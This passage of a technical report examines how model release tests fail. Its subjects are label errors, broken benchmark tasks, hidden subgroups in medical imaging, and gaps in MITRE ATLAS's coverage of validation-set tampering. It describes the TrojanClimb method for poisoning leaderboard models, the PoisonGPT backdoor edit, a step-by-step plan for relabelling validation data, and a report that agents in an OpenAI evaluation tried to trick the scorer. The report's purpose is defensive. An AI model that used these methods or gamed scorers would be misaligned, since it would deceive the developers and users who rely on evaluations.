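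$$\hat p(\tilde y;x)-\max_{j\neq \tilde y}\hat p(j;x),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the label that example $x$ carries in the dataset. A very negative value means that the model strongly prefers another label.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then judged each flagged example independently. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

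| Test set | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.9% |

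Not all of these labels are plainly false. The workers agreed on a different label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. In most of the others, the picture showed both things or neither, or the workers couldn't agree. The count also leaves out errors that the model didn't flag. Experts who reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures found fault with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total to about 20%. But only 3.2% of the sampled pictures had a clear alternative label, and more than half of the faulty ones showed two of the classes.

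Even CIFAR-10's low rate of label errors matters if the release threshold is strict. Workers agreed on a different label for 18 of its test images. A classifier that labelled every image correctly would be marked wrong on those 18, but the 99.9% threshold that Tao and colleagues used as an example allows only 10 errors. To pass, a model would have to repeat some of the labellers' mistakes.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that the overall ranking hardly changed after they removed the label errors. The order changed drastically when they looked only at the pictures with a clear alternative label. On those pictures, NASNet-large ranked first of the 34 with the original labels but 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. This may be because large models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes from the training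 data and then score higher by repeating them in the test, though Northcutt and colleagues did not establish the cause.

Part of the reversal may come from how the pictures were chosen. The network ResNet-50 was used to flag ImageNet labels, and the "corrected" label was the alternative it had predicted. This favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and probably also the similar ResNet-18.

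Northcutt and colleagues also calculated how many more errors would change a developer's choice of model. ResNet-18 would outscore ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose by 6 percentage points. They call this a slight increase, but it triples the share, from 2.9% to 9%. Their simulation reaches that level by discarding about 69% of the correctly labelled pictures. They expect many companies' own datasets to be noisier than these benchmarks, but they did not measure any.

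Newer test sets for language models have similar problems. HH-RLHF is a collection of paired chatbot answers in which people marked the one they preferred, so a wrong label penalises a model for choosing the better answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used AI models from three companies to recheck suspicious labels in the 8,535-pair test set. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 191 as errors, but at least two of the three models flagged only 118, and all three flagged 38.

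Such mistakes can also spread, because publishers seldom revise a benchmark's labels after release and other benchmarks copy them, errors included. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones do. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable label, compared with 3% of the rest. It traced some wrong labels to mechanical labelling rules and others to the datasets from which a benchmark had taken its questions. Two test sets from different publishers can therefore agree because they contain the same errors.

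### Tests that reject correct answers

Many benchmarks for language models use a program to run the model's answer and check whether it works, instead of comparing the answer with a label. In SWE-bench Verified, the model must fix a problem in an open-source software project, and it succeeds if its new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this benchmark in 2024 from an older one. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound.

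OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those the task described. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

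OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Choosing the problems this way also made the audit unlikely to find the opposite flaw, a test so lax that it accepts a wrong solution. Models usually pass such tests, so OpenAI would have had no reason to select those problems. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a separate project, UTBoost, which added tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect solutions that the original tests had accepted.

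OpenAI found another fault that raises scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some of them, presumably because the material was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't specify, and linked it to a later version of the software. OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone trained on the answers to cheat, but the effect on the score is the same whether or not it was deliberate.

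OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 were broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks in groups of five judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

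Some of these faults produce false passes. The engineers chose lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). The scores also suggest that models passed many broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, at least 8 percentage points of its score came from tasks that the agents judged broken, or 14 points by the engineers' count. Some of those passes may be genuine, because a model can guess an unstated requirement, but others may come from lax tests or memorized solutions.

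FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, had a similar share of errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI then checked them by hand and released a new version in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed much the same.

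Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark sometimes changes how models rank. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed the tasks that its automated audit had flagged in five benchmarks, including both versions of SWE-bench, and models changed places on the public leaderboards. If a release gate requires a new model to beat the current one, repairing the test can therefore change whether the new model passes.

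Most of the faults these three audits found make a model look worse than it is. In an ordinary release test, such faults would probably keep a good model from being released. But when a developer tests whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, they can produce a false pass. OpenAI uses results on coding benchmarks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling risky capabilities. If the tests reject correct answers, a model could exceed a safety limit and still appear to be below it. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, but it doesn't report that this has happened.

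Experts had designed and reviewed these benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found defects in two more human-reviewed benchmarks and concluded that several rounds of careful checking may not be enough. Its automated audit of 50 complex tasks, using five AI models, cost less than $15, although experts still had to confirm the findings. A company's private validation set has probably had much less scrutiny than any of these benchmarks.

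### A good average that conceals untreated patients

A test set can also mislead even when its labels are broadly right. In medical imaging, a single label often covers conditions that look different and carry different risks. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contains unlabelled subgroups.

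Their main example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung and can make it collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

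| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not reported |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had been treated with a drain, and the model had apparently learned to detect the drain as well as the disease. It did worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can be fatal without treatment.

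A gate that required an overall AUC of 0.85 would pass this model. The neglected subgroup made up a fifth of all cases, so a failing subgroup can be this large and still be hidden by the average if the labels don't identify it.

In a milder example from the same paper, a model that detects hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Both differences are statistically significant, though the model missed only about 4 subtle fractures and 7 cervical ones.

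Wrong labels and weak subgroups can also occur together. On a dataset of limb X-rays, a model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The dataset's labellers had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so part of the model's apparent weakness may be their mistake. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave minor findings out of their reports. A developer who sees a low score for a subgroup should therefore check its labels before attributing the score to the model.

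Later work has confirmed that chest drains mislead models. Earlier studies found that models detect pneumothorax less reliably in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) trained and tested models on data with the natural mix of drains and found a significant difference in performance between men and women (p < 0.001). When the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). Separate scores for men and women would have revealed the difference, but not that drains caused it.

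*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found signs of the same problem in MedCLIP, a newer model that learns from medical images and text. Among patients without pneumothorax, the model's confidence that the condition was present was higher when the X-ray showed a drain. A second dataset had only four pneumothorax cases, so the result there was very uncertain.

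None of these studies followed patients after a hospital had adopted a model. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say they could easily imagine a regulator approving a model on its overall result and patients coming to harm, but they don't describe a case. Such a failure could be hard to spot because, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the subgroups that matter clinically often don't match the information stored with the images.

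### Leaderboards that other people rely on

Many developers download a model that ranks well on a public leaderboard instead of training their own. The leaderboard then serves as the release test for developers who may never test the model themselves. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could use developers' trust in leaderboards to spread a poisoned model. They reviewed 24 leaderboards and found that half both accepted outside submissions and made their evaluation data or queries public.

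Unknown uploaders can reach a large audience. In May 2025, a compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini that one individual uploaded had about 304,000 downloads, compared with about 316,000 for Microsoft's original.

The attack, called TrojanClimb, usually starts with a respectable public model and trains it further to minimise a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal L=c_{\text{poison}}\,\ell_{\text{poison}}+c_{\text{util}}\,\ell_{\text{util}}+c_{\text{bench}}\,\ell_{\text{bench}}+c_{\text{deanon}}\,\ell_{\text{deanon}}.$$

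Reducing the first loss teaches the model the hidden behaviour, and reducing the second keeps it useful for ordinary tasks. The third measures performance on the leaderboard's test data. Because a perfect score might arouse suspicion, the attacker can aim for a particular rank instead. The fourth is for leaderboards where people vote between anonymous answers. Reducing it makes the model's answers recognisable, so the attacker knows which ones to vote for. The attacker drops any unneeded loss by setting its weight to zero.

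| Leaderboard | Hidden behaviour | How often it worked | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB (document search) | Prefers negative documents about a chosen company | 97.7% | 57 | 26 |
| MTEB | Prefers documents that contain a chosen link | 93.5% | 57 | 34 |
| OpenCompass (text) | Adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 89.9% | 59 | 27 |
| OpenCompass | Gives children's poems an American theme | 83.0% | 59 | 39 |
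| TTSDS (speech) | Sounds sleepy when the text mentions Amazon | 98.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Simulated image leaderboard | Puts a Nike logo on pictures of boys | 96.9% | 6 | 4 |

The text and search models climbed because Suri and colleagues trained them on the public test data. For OpenCompass, they used all 198 questions of the science test that determined the rank, plus 100 poisoned examples. The gain in rank therefore mostly reflects the cheating, which would probably have worked without the poison, but the experiment shows that the poison didn't prevent the gain. The speech leaderboard keeps its reference recordings secret, and the poisoned model fell five places on it. The image model rose without any test data, but Suri and colleagues had assembled that leaderboard themselves, and the model's rank for image quality dropped.

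In this staged experiment, Suri and colleagues calculated the rank each model would have received but submitted nothing, to avoid releasing harmful models. Their survey also lists OpenCompass as closed to outside submissions, so an attacker couldn't have reached 27th place just by sending in a model. MTEB is more exposed because it accepts submissions and lets developers supply scores they have calculated themselves, so a dishonest developer could report a false one.

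They tested the voting attack in simulated contests among 13 or 14 models. They recognised their own model almost every time, but cast no votes. In all these attacks the test data stays intact, and the leaderboard fails because the attacker can read the data or influence the votes. Suri and colleagues recommend publishing only a small part of a benchmark and keeping the rest secret from everyone except trusted auditors.

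### No confirmed case of deliberate tampering

A web search found no confirmed case of someone deliberately altering a validation set to get a model into production, but the search was not systematic and did not cover every entry in the incident databases. Published catalogues of attacks do include demonstrations, such as PoisonGPT, a language model that researchers altered to show how a false fact could spread.

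The nearest insider case was much cruder. The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes an engineer in Beijing who went to prison for deleting his company's models and training data to free server space for his own use. The case shows that an employee may have both the access and a selfish reason to damage a company's data. Unlike a mass deletion, which stops work, a few hundred altered labels might go unnoticed.

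METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents tried to trick the scorer.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a validation set. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) explains that most knowledge of weaknesses in AI systems comes from academics, security companies and developers' own tests. Detecting a real attack can require machine-learning expertise that a company's security team lacks. Companies that detect an attack may have little incentive to disclose it, and they rarely share such information.

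Incident reporting systems aren't well suited to this kind of attack either. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. They might see a deployed model fail, but they would seldom see the validation file. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the OECD defines an AI incident by the harm that occurred, while a security report needs more information about the attacker. If a faulty medical model passed a tampered test, an incident report might record only a wrong diagnosis. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) adds that organisations had no guidance on how to describe AI security incidents.

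Alternatively, such attacks may be rare. An insider who can edit the validation set may also be able to lower the threshold or override a failed test, which takes less effort. The public evidence fits both explanations.

Even an investigator with access to the data could have trouble proving malice. At the average error rate Northcutt and colleagues found, the 100 altered labels that raise a score from 93% to 94% on 10,000 items would be mixed in with about 330 honest mistakes. Altered labels that all matched the model's mistakes would be suspicious, but large models also repeat labellers' honest errors. To tell tampering from honest error, the investigator would need an earlier copy of the labels or a reliable record of who had changed them.

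## How MITRE ATLAS and other catalogues record these attacks

An investigator who found deliberate tampering would need to describe it in terms that other organisations recognise. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, provides such terms in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 edition has entries for poisoned training data, stolen models and hijacked AI agents, but none for falsifying the validation data used to decide whether to release a model.

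### How the catalogue works

The structure of ATLAS comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which MITRE (2026) describes as grounded in real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as logging in with a stolen password, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. ATLAS also lists defences, called mitigations, and case studies of attacks. Each entry has an identifier, such as AML.T0012 for the abuse of existing accounts.

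When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, 14 of the catalogue's 16 tactics came from ATT&CK. The other two, which remain in the catalogue, are specific to AI. In AI Model Access, the attacker gains some level of access to a model. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares the attack, for example by poisoning the model or training a substitute to practise on.

| Edition | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations |
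|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | not listed |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 |

The 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the latest come from a count of the entries in the catalogue's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). ATLAS is still much smaller than ATT&CK, whose section on company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

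New entries come partly from companies and users. In September 2025, MITRE added techniques against AI agents, developed with the security company Zenity, and a case study submitted by a user. A later project called Secure AI produced guidance for simulating attacks. Its first scenarios included prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a chatbot's input (MITRE, 2026). The catalogue therefore grows fastest in the areas its contributors work on. Of the 101 technique names, 13 contain the words "AI Agent" and none refers to validation, testing or evaluation data.

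Since 2025, MITRE has also given each technique a maturity level, which indicates how strong the evidence for its use is. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" means somebody has used it against a realistic system as an exercise, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE rates 45 of the 101 techniques Realized, 51 Demonstrated and 5 Feasible.

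### The entries on corrupted data

Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) applies only to data used for training or fine-tuning, though it describes nearly everything an attacker could do to a validation set. The attacker may add, remove or change samples, alter labels, or interfere with how the data is collected. The older version, MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, began with the broader phrase "datasets used by an AI model" and then referred to the models trained on them. A reader could have stretched that first phrase to cover a validation set, but the July 2026 wording rules this out.

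MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (AML.T0019) is another older entry that is no longer in the catalogue. A new sub-technique, AML.T0115.000, covers the same attack. It describes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset, either a new one or an altered copy of a legitimate one, for others to use in training or fine-tuning. The entry doesn't mention that some of the poison can end up in a validation set split from the same data. Its definition also doesn't cover a developer who uses the dataset only for testing.

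AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) is wider, covering attacks that arrive through hardware, software, models or data that an organisation gets from elsewhere. Its sub-technique on data, AML.T0010.002, includes an attacker changing labels as an outside labelling service produces them for a private dataset. MITRE does not restrict this to training labels, so the entry would cover a validation set that a labelling company had corrupted before delivery. It fits less well if someone edits the file after delivery.

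Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) doesn't specify training data either, but it describes an attacker with a different motive. This attacker damages part of a dataset to make it less useful, reduce trust in it and waste its users' time on corrections. By contrast, someone who falsifies a release test needs the developer to keep trusting the validation set, and the attack works best if nobody finds any errors to correct.

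MITRE ATLAS mentions test data only as something to find or copy. Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) includes training and testing data among the things an attacker might look for in public sources. Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007) includes the systems that manage such data among the things an intruder might look for inside a company. Neither entry covers what an intruder could do by changing the test data.

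Some entries fit particular methods better than they fit the attack as a whole. Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) covers inputs altered to produce an effect the attacker wants. The effects it gives as examples are all failures, such as a wrong answer or a missed detection, but read literally it also covers Tao and colleagues' hypocritical examples, which are altered to produce a right answer. Its sub-technique White-Box Optimization matches their experiments, in which the attacker had full access to the model. Another, Black-Box Transfer, matches the harder case where the attacker must craft the inputs on a substitute model. Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) would cover their imagined road cleaner. No entry describes stealthily biased sampling, which alters no records.

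The catalogue also covers models that pass a sound test. The entry Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) includes damage limited to "targeted categories", which describes a subpopulation attack on one class of inputs. Its parent entry, Manipulate AI Model, covers models that behave as expected except on selected inputs, as backdoored models do. ATLAS catalogues only deliberate attacks, so it does not cover the pneumothorax model that relied on chest drains.

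Neither of the two closest entries fully covers leaderboard cheating. One of them, AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111), describes attackers who build up a trustworthy-looking record before they release something malicious. It lists downloads, GitHub stars, copies of the project and use by other software as signals of that record. A high leaderboard rank, like those in Suri and colleagues' experiments, would serve the same purpose but isn't on the list.

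### One attack, mapped step by step

Suppose a company's new spam filter misses a type of scam that the current filter catches. The new filter gets 9,300 of 10,000 validation messages right (93%), and the release gate requires 94%, so the company would reject it. Its 700 errors include 150 of these scam messages, which it marks "legitimate". A criminal who runs the scam wants the company to release the new filter.

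| Step | What the attacker does | ATLAS tactic | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the company's engineering blog and learns how the gate works | Reconnaissance | Technical Blogs (AML.T0000.002) |
| 2 | Logs in with a data engineer's stolen password | Initial Access | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) |
| 3 | Finds where the company keeps the model and the validation set | Discovery | Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007) |
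| 4 | Copies both | Collection | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) |
| 5 | Runs the copied model privately to see which messages it gets wrong | AI Model Access | Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) |
| 6 | Changes the labels of 100 scam messages to "legitimate" in the stored validation set | **No exact entry** | **No exact entry** |
| 7 | Sends the scam to customers after the filter's release and takes their money | Impact | Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) |

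Step 6 raises the measured accuracy to exactly 94%, and the gate approves the filter. Valid Accounts covers the access the attacker needs for this, since its description includes stolen credentials that give write access to AI artifacts used in development. It doesn't cover changing the labels. The description of the Impact tactic comes close to the result, because it includes business processes that look fine but have been altered to benefit the attacker. However, the catalogue lists no specific technique for attacking a release test in this way.

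An analyst could record step 6 under AML.T0010.002, the sub-technique on data, and explain the rest in a note. The record would then sit among cases of poisoned training data and malware hidden in datasets, so someone searching the catalogue for attacks on release tests would struggle to find it.

The gap also matters when AI red teams (groups that attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses) plan their tests. In an entry added in July 2026, MITRE advises them to use ATLAS techniques to decide which attacks to try. A team that relied only on the catalogue would probably test whether an intruder could poison the training data or steal the model, but might never test whether the intruder could edit the validation labels. In the same entry, MITRE recommends turning confirmed failures into evaluation datasets and deployment criteria, which would give an intruder more files worth editing.

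ATLAS only partly covers other ways of falsifying the gate. AI Software (AML.T0010.001) would cover a malicious version of a public scoring library. Container Registry (AML.T0010.004) covers replacing a packaged model or program in the store from which a CI pipeline fetches it, so it could apply to swapping a model after scoring. No entry specifically covers an employee who lowers the threshold or edits the company's own scoring script.

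### The defences in the catalogue

ATLAS covers the defences better than it covers the attack. It lists the development stages where each mitigation applies, and one of these stages is AI Model Evaluation. The table shows the six mitigations that matter most for a release test.

| Mitigation | What it protects or checks | Listed for the evaluation stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) | Model stores, production models and training data | Yes |
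| Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) | Training data | No |
| Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) | The finished model | Yes |
| Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014) | All AI artifacts | No |
| AI Bill of Materials (AML.M0023) | Everything used to build the AI system | No |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025) | Datasets used for AI applications | No |

The two most useful entries for a validation set are Verify AI Artifacts and Maintain AI Dataset Provenance. Under the first, developers check a cryptographic checksum of every AI artifact to make sure an attacker hasn't modified it. MITRE counts datasets as AI artifacts elsewhere in the catalogue, so this includes validation sets. Under the second, developers record where each dataset came from and every change to it. A provenance hash combines the two. But MITRE lists neither entry for the evaluation stage, so a developer who used the stages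 as a checklist could protect the training data but not the validation set.

The access-control entry is listed for the evaluation stage, but the only data it covers is training data. A company could follow it fully and still let every engineer edit the validation labels.

The ATLAS mitigation Validate AI Model recommends testing for backdoor triggers, data leakage and other signs of an attacker's influence. It also recommends monitoring the training data for drift, which may be a sign of tampering. This advice depends on the tests themselves being sound, and Zeng and colleagues' experiments with contaminated reference sets show why that needs checking.

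MITRE's recommendation to sanitise data covers only training data. A developer who also sanitised validation data would risk removing genuine records from small subgroups, as can happen with Meta-Sift.

D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, doesn't fill the gap. It connects attacks to defences through the digital objects both involve, such as files or accounts. MITRE has not yet linked any objects to the older entry on poisoned training data or to the one on published datasets.

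### What a case study can prove

ATLAS divides its case studies into exercises and incidents. In a typical exercise, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a model similar to one of their own products, which detects traffic between malicious software and the people controlling it. They then altered the traffic until the model no longer recognised it. The exercise showed that the technique works against a realistic model, but not that criminals were using it.

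The catalogue's clearest early incident of poisoned data involves VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and shares them with security companies. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many of the samples had arrived within a short time, all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers found that somebody had used a tool called metame to generate variants of a single file. Some of the variants would not run but were still classified as the same ransomware.

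MITRE lists the attacker as unknown, and its case summary doesn't report damage to any particular model. The case does show that someone put a large number of misleading samples into a shared pool. If a company had drawn both its training and its validation data from that pool, the variants could have reached both. A filter that learned to recognise them would then have scored higher in the test for recognising files that were harmless because they didn't run.

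PoisonGPT, a 2023 exercise, comes closer to a release test. Researchers at the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They used ROME, a method that changes how a model stores a single fact, and the model's other answers stayed largely the same. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

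Mithril Security compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. A developer who used that score as a release test would have had no reason to reject the edited model. The small difference is not very surprising, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space travel. Nobody had tampered with the benchmark. The exercise matches Poison AI Model and Masquerading (AML.T0074), the entry on making malicious files look legitimate, but it does not fill the gap at step 6.

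The maturity levels indicate the strongest evidence MITRE has for each technique, not the number of attacks. Training Data Poisoning has the highest rating, Realized, while the sub-technique on publishing poisoned datasets is only Demonstrated. A technique that one criminal used once could have the same rating as one that criminals use every day. The growth from 66 to 101 techniques in ten months doesn't mean that attacks rose by half, since MITRE also adds entries when it or a partner studies a new kind of system. The absence of an entry is even weaker evidence. Tao and colleagues published working attacks on test images in 2020, before the ATLAS website existed, and such an attack would qualify as Feasible by the catalogue's own definition.

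### Other catalogues, surveys and the AI Act

Other reference works also concentrate on training, as NIST's definition of data poisoning does. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry lists data used for pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding (turning text into numbers a computer can search), but not validation data.

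The research literature has the same emphasis. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, covers only training data poisoning. It sorts attacks by whether they reduce accuracy in general, cause errors on chosen inputs or plant a backdoor. All three categories describe changes to the model, so they don't cover a falsified release test, which leaves the model unchanged.

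SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, comes closer than most catalogues to describing validation-stage poisoning. Its entry on poisoned data, which MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data* reproduces, includes label flipping, biased sampling and the corruption of calibration and ground-truth products. Ground truth is the set of reference answers used to check a measurement or prediction, so someone who corrupted it could falsify a test as well as a training run. But the entry treats these methods as ways of poisoning training data, and it describes the result as a model that behaves incorrectly while appearing valid.

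The EU's AI Act mentions validation and testing data in its rules on data quality, but not in its provisions on attacks. Article 10 sets these quality rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Once the rules apply, training, validation and testing sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will be used on. A validation set that left out most of one region's customers could break this rule even if nobody intended harm.

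Article 15 requires security measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but it defines data poisoning as an attempt to manipulate the training data set. If an attacker relabelled 100 validation messages, the company's validation set would contain errors, which Article 10 covers. Article 15's broader duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses might also apply to the stolen password. That duty covers unauthorised third parties, so it fits less well when an employee has permission to edit the file.

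## Separate performance gates for subgroups

A representative validation set, which Article 10 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, doesn't protect a small subgroup if the release gate checks only the average. A subgroup gate adds a separate threshold for each named subgroup:

$$\text{release } f \text{ if } \hat a\ge a^* \text{ and } L_g\ge t_g \text{ for every named subgroup } g,$$

$$L_g=\hat a_g-1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a_g(1-\hat a_g)}{n_g}}.$$

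Here $\hat a_g$ is the model's measured accuracy in subgroup $g$, $n_g$ is the number of validation items from that subgroup, and $t_g$ is the subgroup's threshold. $L_g$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true accuracy for about 95% of samples. The gate tests $L_g$ instead of $\hat a_g$, so a model that is weak in a subgroup is unlikely to pass because of a lucky draw of items.

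The model in the 10,000-item example passed on its overall score, but it got only 80 of 200 items right in G, or 40%. The margin is 6.8 points either way, so $L_G$ is 33.2%. If the developer also requires 85% in G, the gate blocks the release. To pass, the model would need 179 right answers in G, compared with 41 under the overall threshold alone.

Some subgroups are harder than others, so a developer may prefer to require that a new model do no worse in each subgroup than the current one. That rule would catch an update that gets 49 fewer answers right in G but makes up for them elsewhere. But it would also let an old failure continue. For example, a hospital might approve a new pneumothorax model that is just as bad as its current one for patients without a chest drain.

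### How many items each subgroup needs

A subgroup's score is less certain than the overall score because it comes from fewer items. The table shows the margin of error when the model scores 90% in a subgroup, and the highest plausible failure rate when it makes no errors there.

| Items in the subgroup | 95% margin at 90% accuracy | Highest plausible failure rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±10.7 points | 10% |
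| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3% |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 1.5% |
| 500 | ±2.6 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |

The last column needs a different calculation, because the formula for $L_g$ gives a margin of zero after a perfect score, however few the items. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A model that gets all 30 items right could therefore fail 10% of the time. Thirty items are too few to demonstrate 95% accuracy, which would take about 60 items without an error.

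Random sampling is an inefficient way to enlarge a rare subgroup. G makes up 2% of the inputs, so a developer who wanted 500 items from it would have to label about 25,000 random inputs. Collecting items from G on purpose takes much less work, but the overall score must then weight each subgroup by its real share, or G will count for too much. An attacker also has to alter more records to falsify G's score when the test set contains more items from G.

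### The cost of testing many subgroups

The rule above requires $L_G$ to clear the threshold in every subgroup, and adding more subgroups doesn't weaken this protection. If the true accuracy in G is below 85%, $L_G$ will clear 85% in fewer than 5% of samples, and good scores elsewhere can't compensate. But the gate also blocks many good models. Suppose there are fifty subgroups, each with 200 separate items and an 85% threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 95% in every subgroup passes all fifty about 98% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 90% in every subgroup, still five points above the threshold, has about a 65% chance of passing each one and almost no chance of passing all fifty.

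A more lenient rule assumes that the model is sound and blocks it only when a subgroup scores clearly below its threshold. The developer might set the cut-off so that a subgroup whose true accuracy is exactly at the threshold causes a false alarm 5% of the time. With fifty such subgroups, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

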